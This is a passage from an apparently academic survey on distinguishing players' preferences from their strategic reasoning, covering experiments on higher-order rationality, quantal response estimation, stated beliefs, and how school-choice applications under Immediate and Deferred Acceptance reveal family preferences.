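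Observers who allow for teaching fare better in later work. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked 99 people to advise tourists who were picking mushrooms. The advisers could name a mushroom to pick or say how valuable a feature was, such as spots. They mostly named a mushroom when the tourist was visiting one patch and described a feature when more patches would follow. A simulated listener that took this advice literally averaged 0.79 points per choice in future patches. A second listener inferred both what the mushrooms were worth and, from the type of advice, how far ahead the adviser was thinking. It averaged 0.94. Two listeners that each assumed a fixed number of patches averaged 0.83 and 0.91.

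All these listeners did better than the literal one, unlike Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot. The difference may arise because a listener who takes "pick the spotted red one" literally learns nothing about other mushrooms, and so has more to gain by asking why the adviser said it. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports a similar pattern in simulations, where taking into account that the demonstrator was teaching helped most when the learner had few demonstrations.

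## Experiments that separate preferences from reasoning

Unlike most observers, an experimenter can change the game. To find out whether a player thinks about her opponents' incentives, the experimenter can change only the opponents' payoffs and see whether she acts differently. If she cares only about her own money, the change can affect her choice only through her belief about what the opponents will do. The firm that built a superstore against a reluctant rival and a kiosk against an eager one would change its choice in such an experiment.

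A player who doesn't change her action when her opponents' payoffs change may still have predicted their behavior correctly, because the same action may be best for her before and after the change. Experimenters therefore choose payoffs for which a correct prediction calls for a different action. Players who care about their opponents' money pose a harder problem. Such a player might change her action even if her belief about what her opponents will do stays the same, because her action now affects their earnings differently. Unless the design prevents this, a change of action could reflect either her reasoning or her preferences.

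### Four players in a ring

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used two games in which four players form a ring. Each player's earnings depend on their own action and the next player's, with player 1 following player 4. Each player has three actions, and one of player 4's is dominant. The games differ only in player 4's payoffs, which make a different action dominant in each.

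Every subject played all four positions in both games. A rational subject switches actions in position 4, where her own payoffs have changed. If she also believes that others are rational, she expects player 4 to switch, so she switches in position 3 too. To switch in position 2, she must also expect player 3 to predict player 4's switch. Switching in position 1 requires one more step of this reasoning.

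| positions in which the subject switches | what this requires | subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 only | she is rational | 27 |
| 3 and 4 | she also believes that others are rational | 31 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | she also believes that others believe this | 25 |
| all four | at least one further step | 26 |

Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* lists every choice made by the 116 subjects. Of these subjects, 79 fit one of the four patterns exactly, and another 30 are one choice away from a pattern. Kneeland classed the other 7 as not rational. Nine of the 30 switched in positions 1, 3 and 4 but not in position 2. They are one choice away from both the second and the fourth patterns, and Kneeland placed them in the second.

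The classification needs an assumption beyond rationality. As Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg (2017) explain in *How Many Levels Do Players Reason?*, a choice alone reveals only the highest level of reasoning consistent with it. Someone who never thought about player 4 might choose the right action by luck. Kneeland assumes that a subject who reasons only a certain number of steps ignores changes in payoffs more steps away than that. Such a subject acts the same way in both games, so she cannot be right in both. Unlike a level-k model, this assumption does not specify what she believes about the other players.

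The ring also makes altruism a poor explanation for much of the switching. In position 3, a subject's action affects only her own earnings and player 2's, and both payoff tables are the same in the two games. If she adds some fraction of other people's earnings to her own, she has no reason to switch unless she expects someone else to act differently. The same is true in position 2. In position 1, however, her action affects player 4, whose table has changed, so she might switch for player 4's sake. Altruism could therefore most easily be mistaken for reasoning in position 1, which tests the highest order of reasoning.

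The numbers may also be specific to these games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can affect, and even invalidate, the order of rationality an experimenter identifies.

### Doubting that the opponent is rational

Half of Kneeland's subjects stopped after one or two steps. They may have been unable to follow longer chains of "I think that you think", or they may have followed them easily but not believed that everyone else was rational. The second kind of player is harder for an observer to read, because her belief responds to her opponents' payoffs, but not in the way it would if she believed they were rational.

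*Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) begins with an example that uses a pair of two-player games. One player has these payoffs in both games.

| | opponent plays a | opponent plays b | opponent plays c | opponent plays d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| player plays a | 8 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| player plays b | 16 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| player plays c | 15 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
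| player plays d | 14 | 6 | 20 | 10 |

The opponent's dominant action is a in the first game and d in the second. A player who is certain the opponent is rational should play b in the first game, for a payoff of 16, and a in the second, for 18. A player who thinks the opponent's choice does not depend on payoffs expects the same behaviour in both games, and so plays the same action in both.

Now suppose she gives a probability of 4/5 to a rational opponent and 1/5 to one who always chooses the action that might pay 6, because 6 is their lucky number. The superstitious opponent plays c in the first game and a in the second. Her best response is then d in the first game and a in the second. In the first game, d has an expected payoff of 15.2, compared with 13.2 for b. She switches between games, so she must have taken the opponent's payoffs into account. But she plays d rather than b in the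 first game, so she can't have been certain that the opponent was rational.

An observer who ignored this possibility could get her preferences wrong. Suppose he sees her play d in the first game but does not know that her payoff from d against a is 14. If he assumes she was certain of facing a rational opponent, he will infer that this payoff is at least 16. Her actual belief implies only that it is at least 11.5.

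Friedenberg and Kneeland ran a four-player version with 295 students, each of whom made eight choices as in Kneeland's experiment. From each student's choices, they worked out the largest number of steps of belief in rationality she could have and the smallest number of steps of a looser kind of reasoning she must have used. The looser kind assumes only that opponents follow some method that takes account of payoffs, whether or not they are rational. Friedenberg and Kneeland call such opponents "strategic", a very broad use of the word. If the second number is larger, an inability to reason further can't explain why the student's belief in rationality stopped where it did.

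The researchers found this gap in 159 of the 267 students they could classify, or 60 per cent. Almost half the students showed no belief in others' rationality, yet explaining the choices of half of them required four steps of the looser reasoning. The method takes the largest number of steps for belief in rationality and the smallest for the looser reasoning, so it should understate how common the gap is.

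Random mistakes might also make a player switch between the wrong actions. To check this, Friedenberg and Kneeland gave half the students a second version that rearranged only the inferior actions of the player with the dominant action. A student who believed in rationality but made occasional slips should have played the same way in either version. The two groups played differently, and the share with a gap was 67 per cent in one version and 51 per cent in the other. In all, 88 per cent of students behaved as if they thought opponents were more likely to choose actions with better payoffs, judged by the best case, the worst case or the total. All three criteria rank the actions in the same order in these games, so the experiment cannot show which one the students had in mind.

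Doubting the other players' rationality was also more profitable. Among the students who needed four steps of the looser reasoning, those who played as if everyone were rational would have earned 13.31 pounds on average against the actual choices of the whole group, while those who doubted this at some point would have earned 14.61 pounds.

### Players who may have no definite belief

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models assume that each player expects the others to reason less deeply than she does. A player who thinks an opponent reasons further than she can follow may be unable to predict that opponent at all. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, looked for behaviour that would reveal beliefs that these models rule out.

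Halevy and colleagues asked 235 participants to choose an action in several games and to state how much each game was worth to them, once with an undergraduate as the opponent and once with a doctoral student in economics. In one game, a player can use the opponent's rationality to predict their move. In another, the opponent's rationality doesn't help predict their move, but the payoffs mean that everyone who fits the standard models should value this game strictly more. In 258 of the 470 comparisons, or 55 per cent, participants valued the predictable game at least as highly. When the researchers excluded people whose other choices looked inconsistent, or who might simply have liked small games or games with an obvious equilibrium, the share stayed between 51 and 55 per cent.

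It is less clear that the participants were worried about cleverer opponents. Of the 78 who ranked the two games differently for the two opponents, 49 favoured the predictable game only against the undergraduate and 29 only against the economist. Halevy and colleagues had expected more people to favour it only against the economist. Participants might also have favoured the predictable game because they disliked unknown odds, which would be a matter of preference rather than reasoning.

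An observer may try to infer the belief behind a choice when the player never had one. A rule such as maxmin or minimax regret might then describe her better than any probability.

### Quantal response

These experiments, and any estimates of preferences based on them, have to allow for mistakes. The usual way is quantal best response, or *quantal response* for short, in which the probability of each action a is proportional to exp(λU(a)). As Chui (2023) explains in *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents*, this formula follows if the player responds to the expected utility of each action plus a random disturbance that the observer can't see, and the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like.

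When λ is 0, she ignores utility and is equally likely to choose any action. As λ grows, her behaviour approaches a best response. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every player responds in this way to the actual frequencies of the others' actions. Nash equilibrium is the limiting case in which players make no mistakes.

If a player sometimes makes mistakes, an observer can learn more about the size of its payoffs. Suppose a firm expects to gain g from entering each of 100 identical markets. If it always best responds, it enters them all whenever g is positive, so the observer learns only that g is positive. If it responds quantally with λ = 1, it enters about 73 of them when g is 1 and about 95 when g is 3, so the observer can estimate g from how often it enters.

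But the observer has to know λ. A firm with g = 2 and λ = 0.5 also enters 73 markets, because only the product of the two numbers matters. The observer can separate them by adding something of known value. If a subsidy of 1 for entering raises the number of entries to 88, λ is 1 and g is 1. If it raises the number only to 82, λ is 0.5 and g is 2. (This assumes that the subsidy doesn't change what the firm expects of its rival.)

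The shape of the disturbances is also a substantial assumption. Chui cites a result by Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok that, without further restrictions, some quantal response equilibrium fits any behaviour in a single game. As with explanation by indifference, the observer can then explain everything, but now by a convenient pattern of mistakes.

### Recovering a value hidden from the estimator

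With real firms, nobody can check an estimated preference against the truth. Daniel Chui, Jason Hartline and James Wright avoided this problem in *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* by choosing the true value themselves and withholding it from the estimation procedure.

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and each saw 24 games in random order. Each game had two players, three actions per player, and random payoffs between 0 and 100 points. The main analysis used 185 participants, who saw each game only once and so had no chance to learn how others played it.

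The participants saw only points. Afterwards, the researchers rewrote every payoff as

payoff = vx + p,

where x is a quantity of some imaginary good, v is the value of one unit and p is a payment, which can be negative. With v set at 20, for example, a payoff of 60 might become 2.5 units of the good and a payment of 10. The estimation procedure received x, p and the participants' choices, and had to work out v. Because the participants had never seen the good, their arithmetic couldn't distort the result, and the researchers could reuse the same choices with values of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. They split the payoffs in 25 random ways for each value.

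The payment serves the same purpose as the subsidy in the entry example. When the researchers left it out, their best model estimated a true value of 5 as about 54 and a true value of 20 as about 44.

They compared models with two components. The strategic component was Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium or a *quantal cognitive hierarchy*, a cognitive hierarchy whose players above level 0 respond quantally. The non-strategic component was either uniform play or a richer mixture of rules. In the mixture, players may favour the action with the highest best-case payoff, the highest worst-case payoff, the highest possible total payoff for both players or the most equal possible outcome, or they may choose at random. All of these rules meet Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition of non-strategic behaviour. They estimated the weights on the rules together with v.

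The table shows the average error as a fraction of the true value, so 0.05 means that the estimate was 5 per cent out.

| strategic component | non-strategic component | v = 5 | v = 10 | v = 20 | v = 40 | v = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | none | 10.41 | 2.88 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| quantal response equilibrium | none | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| quantal response equilibrium | uniform play | 8.27 | 2.04 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
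| quantal cognitive hierarchy | uniform play | 1.93 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| quantal cognitive hierarchy | rich rules | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| quantal response equilibrium | rich rules | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| none | rich rules | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The Nash estimates were very inaccurate for low values. When v was 5, they were out by about 52 on average, and even when v was 80 they were out by about 16. In both of the first two rows, the researchers assumed that players knew how often the others chose each action, so wrong assumptions about beliefs can't explain the difference between the rows. What differs is how the researchers treated mistakes. For the Nash estimates, they fixed λ at 100, which leaves almost no room for error. With no room at all, one bad choice by one participant would have ruled out every value of v. For quantal response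 equilibrium, they estimated λ from the data, and the relative error at v = 5 fell from 10.41 to 0.14.

Adding non-strategic players helped only if their rules used the payoffs. A player who chooses uniformly at random behaves the same way whatever the good's value, v, so a model that attributes choices to such players discards any information those choices contain about v. A player who picks the action with the highest best-case payoff reveals something about v, because v determines which action that is. With rich rules, both strategic models estimated v to within 8 per cent at every value tested.

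Perhaps most surprisingly, the model in the last row, in which nobody thinks about anyone else's choice, recovered v about as well as quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone predicts the others correctly. This model did worse at a second task, in which the researchers estimated v and the behavioural parameters from half of the games and predicted the participants' average payoff in the other half. Its error there ranged from 0.18 to 0.56, against 0.07 to 0.12 for the quantal cognitive hierarchy with rich rules. In games like these, an observer may be able to ignore people's strategic reasoning when estimating what they value, but probably not when predicting the outcome of a new game.

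The two best models also give different estimates of how much strategic reasoning there was. In the combined data from the two groups that played unselected, randomly generated games, the estimated share of behaviour from non-strategic players was between 42 and 58 per cent under quantal response equilibrium with rich rules, depending on v. The estimates for the hierarchy imply that about 60 to 75 per cent was at level 0. So a good estimate of v doesn't require a settled account of how people reason.

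Chui and colleagues gave everyone the same v, so the experiment can't show whether the method would detect that one person values the good more than another. Observers of auctions and markets usually want to know this. A high bid there could come from a high value or from an unusual way of reasoning, and the estimator would have to separate the two for each person.

The experiment also can't show how much the participants cared about each other. A person who favours the outcome with the highest total may be using a shortcut, or may want both players to do well. The model treats this behaviour as a non-strategic rule and assumes the person's utility is selfish. It can recover v correctly in both cases because v is only the rate at which the good converts into points, but for the same reason v doesn't show whether the participants were generous.

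### Stated beliefs that players do not act on

Asking players what they expect reduces the guesswork, but people often fail to best respond to their own stated beliefs. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker, among others, compared stated beliefs with actions in games that people played once. Across these studies, players best responded 54 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected from choosing at random among three actions.

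A later experiment at the University of Nottingham was designed to make best responding as easy as possible. It used eight games with three actions for each player. Before choosing, each of 100 students ranked all the possible pairs of payoffs by preference, then estimated how many of the ten students in the other role would choose each action. Both answers stayed on the screen while they chose. Even so, they chose the action with the highest expected earnings, given their own stated beliefs, only 54 per cent of the time. Allowing for a dislike of risk made no difference.

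The rankings let the experimenters check whether the students were maximising something other than their own money. When they used each student's own ranking instead of earnings to define a best response, the rate of best response rose to 57 per cent. The whole improvement came from the 44 students whose rankings showed a dislike of unequal payoffs. Their rate rose from 54 to 61 per cent, while the rate for the 55 students whose rankings looked selfish stayed at 55 per cent.

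Social preferences therefore explain some of the apparent mistakes, but not many. The test may understate their importance because it treats the gap between a player's first- and second-ranked payoff pairs as equal to the gap between the second and third, although a player weighing probabilities may care much more about one gap than the other. A ranking of payoff pairs also can't capture a wish to repay kindness, which depends on what the other player chose and could have chosen.

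Much of what remained looks like quantal response, since mistakes became rarer as they became more expensive. The average mistake cost about 2 pounds in expected earnings, in games that paid at most 10 pounds. The students also tended to avoid an action that could give the lowest payoff in the game, even when it was their best response, as a cautious player using maxmin might.

These results weaken the case for asking a player like Alice, the poker player who might have wanted to lose, what she believed. Even if she answers honestly, she may not have acted on the belief she reports. If an observer had trusted the selfish students' stated beliefs and insisted on exact best responses, he would have concluded in 45 per cent of cases that they were not trying to earn as much as they could. Asking does not seem to change how people play, though, since another 94 students played the same games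 without answering any questions first and chose each kind of action about as often.

### Generosity that looks like foresight

Sometimes an observer can explain the same behaviour by either reasoning or preferences. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) study a *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. In their version, a stag was worth 20 points to each hunter and a rabbit was worth 10 points to whoever caught it.

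Suppose, to simplify, that each hunter chooses once. A hunter thinks that her partner will go for the stag with probability p, and she values her partner's points at w times her own. Going for the stag earns her 20p instead of 10, and it also gives a partner who went for the stag 20 points instead of none. So she should go if

20p(1 + w) ≥ 10.

A selfish hunter goes for the stag if she thinks p, the probability that her partner will go too, is at least 1/2. A hunter who hasn't thought about her partner's aims and puts p at 0.3 also goes if w, the weight she gives her partner's payoff, is at least 2/3. An observer who sees only that she went for the stag can't tell whether she thought about her partner's aims or was generous.

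Yoshida and colleagues prove more generally that, in hunts with many moves, two unsophisticated hunters, who never consider each other's aims, would behave exactly like two sophisticated selfish hunters if given the right rewards. Each sophisticated hunter models the other's aims, the other's model of her own aims, and so on until further steps make no difference. The immediate reward an unsophisticated hunter needs at each position is the position's long-run value to a sophisticated hunter minus what the unsophisticated hunter would expect to gain from there in later moves. These rewards make positions attractive if they are good for the partner, so the unsophisticated hunter appears to be an altruist.

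The match holds only once the sophisticated hunters have settled into an equilibrium. Before that, a hunter who models her partner learns from the partner's moves and adjusts, while the unsophisticated altruist keeps the same strategy. In the simplified hunt, if the partner starts going after rabbits and p falls to 0.1, the selfish hunter stops going for the stag, but the altruist keeps going for it because she still puts p at 0.3.

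Yoshida and colleagues looked for this kind of adjustment in six people, who each played 40 rounds on a grid with two computer programs as partners. One program usually went for a rabbit, and the other pursued the stag even when a rabbit was close by. The researchers compared eight models in which the person used a fixed strategy against eight in which the person inferred how sophisticated the partner was. The inference models explained the data better, and in the best one, people considered partners up to the fifth level of sophistication. This is far deeper than the reasoning in most one-shot experiments, perhaps because repeated play lets people learn about their partners.

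Six people is a very small sample, and the comparison rules out only altruism that never changes. Someone who likes to help only cooperative partners would also adjust to what the partner does. An experimenter could test for this in the simplified hunt by raising the value of a rabbit to 21 points. A selfish hunter would then never go for the stag, whatever she expected her partner to do. A hunter who was sure her partner would go for the stag and wanted to repay that would still join in if she valued the partner's points at least a twentieth as much as her own.

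## School applications read as truthful and as strategic

Many cities ask families to rank schools and then assign children by a fixed procedure, called a *mechanism*. Popular schools run out of places, so each family's result depends on what the others submit. A list is therefore an action in a game, and what it reveals depends on the mechanism and on what the family expected. Officials have often read the lists as plain statements of preference. Boston, as Agarwal and Somaini (2018) note in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, once used the number of applications to a school as an indicator of the school's performance.

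### Two ways of assigning places

Most of the debate is about two mechanisms. Both start with the families' lists and each school's number of places and order of priority. A school might put siblings of current pupils first and settle ties by lottery.

*Immediate Acceptance*, also called the Boston mechanism, works as follows.

1. Each school considers only the children who listed it first. It admits them in order of priority until it runs out of places or applicants, and these admissions are final.
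2. Each school with places left considers the rejected children who listed it second, and admits them in the same way.
3. The schools continue with third choices, fourth choices and so on.

*Deferred Acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962, makes no admission final until the end.

1. Each child applies to the first school on their list. Each school holds on to the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
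2. Each rejected child applies to the next school on their list. Each school compares the new applicants with those it is holding, keeps the ones with the highest priority, and rejects the rest.
3. This continues until no school rejects anyone. The children then get the places that the schools are holding for them.

Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each, and all three give priority to Mia, then Leo, then Zoe. Mia and Leo like A best, then B, then C. Zoe likes B best, then A, then C.

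If everyone is truthful under Immediate Acceptance, Mia gets A and Zoe gets B in the first round. A rejects Leo, and B is already full, so he ends up at C. He could have had B by listing it first, because he has priority over Zoe. Under Deferred Acceptance, Zoe's first-round place at B is only provisional. When Leo applies in the second round, B accepts him and rejects her, and she ends up at C. Leo therefore gets B without listing it first.

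Deferred Acceptance is *strategy-proof*, meaning that a truthful list is a dominant action for every child, as long as families can list every school at no cost. This is easiest to see when all schools rank the children in the same order, as they do here. The result is then the same as if the children took turns, in order of priority, choosing from the remaining places. A child's list can't change what is left when their turn comes, so they lose nothing by giving their true order. This argument fails if the length of lists is limited. If each child could list only one school, Leo would do better to list B than A, since Mia would take A.

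### One list, two readings

Suppose a family lists school B first and A second. A place at A is worth a to the family, a place at B is worth b, and anything else is worth nothing. An observer who reads the list as truthful infers that b is at least as large as a.

Now suppose the city uses Immediate Acceptance. The family thinks its child has a 0.2 chance of getting into A by listing it first and a 0.9 chance of getting into B by listing it first. It expects both schools to fill in the first round. Listing A first is worth 0.2a, and listing B first is worth 0.9b. Listing B first is a best response if b is at least two ninths of a, so even a family that values A four times as much as B would put B first.

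If a family with the same beliefs lists A first, it must value A at least four and a half times as much as B. An observer who reads both lists as truthful may therefore underestimate how much both families want the popular school.

Under Deferred Acceptance, a child rejected by A still has the full 0.9 chance at B. If the two chances are independent, listing A first is worth 0.2a + 0.8 × 0.9b, and listing B first is worth 0.9b + 0.1 × 0.2a. Listing B first is optimal when

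0.18b ≥ 0.18a,

which is the same condition as in the truthful reading. The number 0.18 is the chance that both schools would admit the child, and the order of the list matters only in that case. If the child had no chance at A, the condition would be 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any a and b. The observer would then learn nothing from where the family put A, or from its leaving A out.

### Reading the lists in Cambridge

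Agarwal and Somaini studied kindergarten applications in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 2004 to 2008. About 400 children a year applied to 13 schools, and each family could list up to three programmes. The city used a form of Immediate Acceptance that gave children priority at schools their siblings attended and at the two schools closest to home. It also reserved places for children who qualified for free or cheaper school lunches. Children who did not qualify had on average a 22 per cent chance of getting into the popular Graham & Parks school if they listed it first, and almost no chance if they listed it second.

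To check whether families responded to these incentives, Agarwal and Somaini compared homes on either side of the line where a school stops being one of the two closest. How much families like a school should fade gradually with distance, but priority ends at the line. The share of families listing a school first dropped by 5.75 percentage points at the line. The drop was 7.3 points for competitive schools and about 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for schools that rarely turned anyone away. Families could have chosen their homes with priority in mind, but house prices showed no evidence of this. At least some families, then, were not listing schools in their true order of preference.

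Agarwal and Somaini therefore treated each list as a choice among lotteries. Every possible list gives a child some chance of a place at each school, and the family picks the list with the highest expected utility. Nobody had recorded the families' beliefs, so the researchers tried three assumptions:

- families knew their true chances;
- families expected the chances from the year before;
- families knew the average chances but ignored their own priority.

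Redrawing the pool of applicants 1,000 times and rerunning the mechanism gave estimates of the true chances of admission. Given these estimates, 97.3 per cent of the lists were optimal for some preferences.

Treating applications as strategic raised some estimates of a school's popularity and lowered others. Agarwal and Somaini measured preferences by how far a family would travel. Among families who paid for lunches, Graham & Parks was worth 1.29 miles more than the average school if the lists were truthful, and 1.93 miles more if families were strategic and knew their chances of admission. Among families who qualified for help with lunches, the strategic reading lowered the estimate from 0.40 miles above average to 0.20 miles below. The school rarely rejected their children, so fear of rejection could not explain why few of them applied.

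Assuming families knew their chances of admission, 83 per cent of children got the school they listed first, but only 72 per cent got their true favourite. A city that judged its system by the listed choices would therefore overrate the system.

The two readings also lead to different conclusions about which mechanism is better. If the lists were truthful, switching to Deferred Acceptance would benefit the average child by the equivalent of 0.065 miles. If families were strategic and knew their chances, it would leave the average child worse off by the equivalent of 0.078 miles. Immediate Acceptance makes it risky to list a popular school first, so the families who do so tend to be those who want the school most. Deferred Acceptance does not account for how strongly families feel, but it does more for children who have to settle for a fourth or fifth choice. This advantage is much larger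 on the truthful reading, which implies that about half the children would accept five or more of the schools rather than go unassigned. On the strategic reading, about half would accept at most two.

That last estimate depends heavily on the assumed beliefs. If a family knows its chances and still ranks a long shot second or third, it must dislike the safer schools it left out, but a family that misjudged its chances might submit the same list while liking those schools well enough. The estimated difference between the mechanisms in Cambridge was small in any case, at 0.078 miles (about 125 metres), and it was not statistically significant if families relied on the previous year's chances.

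### Asking families about their chances

For *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman interviewed 417 households in New Haven, Connecticut, where the city assigned high school places by Immediate Acceptance in 2017 and by a very similar mechanism in 2015. They asked each family which school it had liked best and what chance of admission it would have expected from various applications.

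Of the families who applied, 32 per cent did not put their stated favourite school first. About half of these made a mistake, because they would have had a better chance of admission at their favourite than at the school they put first. The families' estimates of their chances were wrong by 37 percentage points on average. They also underestimated how much a child's chances at a school fall when it is lower on the list.

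An error of 37 percentage points would matter a great deal in the small example. A family that believed its chance of admission to A was 0.57 instead of 0.2 would list B first only if b was at least 0.63a. An observer using the true chances would set that threshold at 0.22a.

Families chose according to their beliefs about their chances of admission. Among families whose children had the same true chances, the most optimistic quarter were 17 percentage points more likely to list their favourite school first than the least optimistic quarter. Once Kapor and colleagues controlled for beliefs, true chances did not predict whether a family listed its favourite first. An observer who substitutes true chances for beliefs is therefore using the wrong numbers, even if the families are doing their best.

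Using surveyed beliefs also reverses the ranking of the mechanisms, in the opposite direction from Cambridge. When Kapor and colleagues assumed that families knew their chances, switching to Deferred Acceptance left the average family worse off by the equivalent of 1.8 miles per trip. With the surveyed beliefs, the switch made the average family better off by the equivalent of 3.9 miles, because families would no longer lose places through miscalculation. Giving every family accurate beliefs would have helped slightly more, but families who had used the district's information were no more accurate than the rest.

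The interviews took place after families knew their results, and only 72 per cent of applicants correctly recalled which school they had listed first. Excluding the rest did not change the findings. A more serious worry is that Kapor and colleagues assume families maximise expected utility given their beliefs, which students in the Nottingham experiment often failed to do. The New Haven families had far more at stake and much longer to decide, but the survey can't show how carefully they calculated.

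### Two kinds of family in Barcelona

Alternatively, some families may be strategic and others not. Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell (2020), in *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, estimated such a mixture for Barcelona, which uses a version of Immediate Acceptance. In their model, non-strategic families list schools in their true order, and strategic families maximise expected utility given their chances of admission. Families could list ten of the city's more than 300 schools, which allows more than a trillion trillion lists. That is too many to compare one by one, so Calsamiglia and colleagues found the best list by backward induction from the last choice to the first.

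According to Agarwal and Somaini, the Barcelona study found that over 94 per cent of families were strategic. Using their own version of the mixture model, they estimated that about two thirds were strategic in Cambridge. Agarwal and Somaini prove that almost any list is optimal for some preferences, so a family that looks naive may just have unusual tastes. To tell the two types of family apart, both studies therefore assume that strategic and non-strategic families with the same observed characteristics have the same distribution of tastes. If the parents who study the admission rules also care more about exam results, the estimates will confuse strategic behaviour with differences in taste.

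Calsamiglia and colleagues could at least test their model on new data. In 2007 Barcelona redrew its school zones, which changed where each child had priority. The city announced this on 27 March, and families had to submit their lists by 20 April, so few could have moved house in response. In the model, a change of priority affects only the strategic families' lists. The researchers estimated the model on the 2006 lists and found that it also matched the 2007 lists. This is better evidence for the model than a good fit to the 2006 lists, because the 2007 lists were not used to estimate it.

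Calsamiglia and colleagues calculated that Deferred Acceptance would leave the average Barcelona family worse off by the equivalent of €1,020. The table compares this with the results for the other two cities.

| city | how the researchers read the lists | average effect of switching to Deferred Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | truthful | gain of 0.07 miles |
| Cambridge | strategic, with correct beliefs | loss of 0.08 miles |
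| New Haven | strategic, with correct beliefs | loss of 1.8 miles |
| New Haven | strategic, with surveyed beliefs | gain of 3.9 miles |
| Barcelona | a mixture of truthful and strategic | loss of €1,020 |

Every study that assumed strategic families had accurate beliefs favoured Immediate Acceptance. Researchers measured families' beliefs in only one of the three cities, New Haven, and there they reached a different conclusion. Many New Haven families tried to be strategic but made mistakes, and neither type in the Barcelona model describes them.

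### Leaving out the impossible

Using lists from a city with Deferred Acceptance does not fully avoid this problem, because a truthful list, though dominant there, may get a student the same school as another list would. Leo can leave A off his list and still get B, because Mia takes A anyway. Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, call this "skipping the impossible". It is most likely where students know their priority in advance, for instance because schools rank them by marks.

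Fack and colleagues studied 1,590 students who applied to the 11 public high schools in southern Paris in 2013 and could each list up to eight schools. Each student had the same priority at every school, based on marks, with a large bonus for students from low-income families. For each of the four most selective schools, almost every student with high enough priority to get in listed it. Below the *cutoff*, the lowest priority that the school admitted, the share of students who listed it fell quickly as priority fell. Even if stronger students like selective schools more, that would not explain why the decline began at the cutoff. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for distance and for exam results that did not count towards admission.

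Fack and colleagues therefore looked for an assumption that does not require truthful lists, and chose *stability*. As Che, Grenet and He (2025) define it in *Allocating Students to Schools*, an assignment is stable if

- no student would rather have no place than the one they got;
- no student prefers a school that still has an empty place;
- no student has *justified envy*, which means preferring a school that admitted someone with lower priority.

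If every student prefers any place to none, stability means that each student is at their favourite *feasible* school, where a school is feasible if the student's priority reaches its cutoff. The observer can work out from admission records which schools were feasible for each student, and can then infer from a stable assignment that the student likes their own school at least as much as any other feasible one.

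Fack and colleagues give an example with four schools whose cutoffs are 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. A student with priority 0.5 at all of them lists school 1, then school 3, and gets into school 3.

| the observer assumes | what the observer infers |
|---|---|
| she listed her favourites in order and left out the rest | she prefers 1 to 3, and 3 to both 2 and 4 |
| she listed schools in her true order but may have left out any of them | she prefers 1 to 3 |
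| the assignment is stable | she prefers 3 to 4 |

She may have left out school 2 because it is the hardest to get into. Only an observer who reads the whole list as truthful will conclude that she likes it less than school 3.

An observer who assumes stability ignores what the student believed and treats her as if she had seen the final cutoffs and chosen on her own from the schools that would admit her. This is a reasonable approximation in a large city, because one student's list barely affects the cutoffs. Fack and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the share of students who miss their favourite feasible school tends to zero as the numbers of students and places grow. In their simulations with 500 students, six schools and lists of up to four, almost every student got their favourite feasible school, although only 39 per cent had listed their true favourites in order.

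### Testing truthfulness and stability

If students in the Paris data had listed their favourite schools truthfully, preferences estimated from their lists and from their assignments should have differed only by chance. The differences were too large for that (p < 0.01). For example, the estimated value of one school, which 61 per cent of students left off their lists, exceeded that of the least selective school by the equivalent of 1.6 kilometres of travel assuming truthful lists, but 4.5 kilometres assuming a stable assignment. The estimates that assumed stability also predicted 38 per cent of students' assignments correctly, compared with 22 per cent for those that assumed truthfulness.

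Fack and colleagues also tested whether any preferences could fit both a stable assignment and the order of schools within the lists. They found no significant conflict, but the statistical methods available for such tests are conservative and may miss a real one. The test of truthfulness relies on a formula for how students value schools, and a wrong formula could also make the two estimates differ.

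Stability can fail when students guess the cutoffs wrongly. Suppose Leo leaves A off his list because he expects Mia to take it, and Mia moves away. A now has an empty place that Leo would have got, but he goes to B. An observer who assumes stability will wrongly infer that he prefers B to A. Fack and colleagues expect more such cases when

- there are few students or places;
- lists are short, or adding a school is costly;
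- students do not know how schools will rank them, for instance because a lottery follows the applications;
- cutoffs are hard to predict.

Paris did well on the last point, since the cutoffs in 2013 were close to those of the year before.

Immediate Acceptance can also produce unstable assignments. When all three children were truthful, Leo went to C while B admitted Zoe, who had lower priority there than Leo. In Cambridge, Agarwal and Somaini estimated that 2.5 per cent of children had justified envy if families were strategic and knew their chances, and nearly 8 per cent if they were truthful.

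Mistakes in the lists affect stability less than one might expect. Fack and colleagues cite research on university admissions in Australia and elsewhere in which many applicants made clear errors, but few of the errors affected where anyone went. A student who leaves out a school that would never admit them gets the same assignment, so the omission doesn't hurt the student or mislead an observer who looks only at the assignment.

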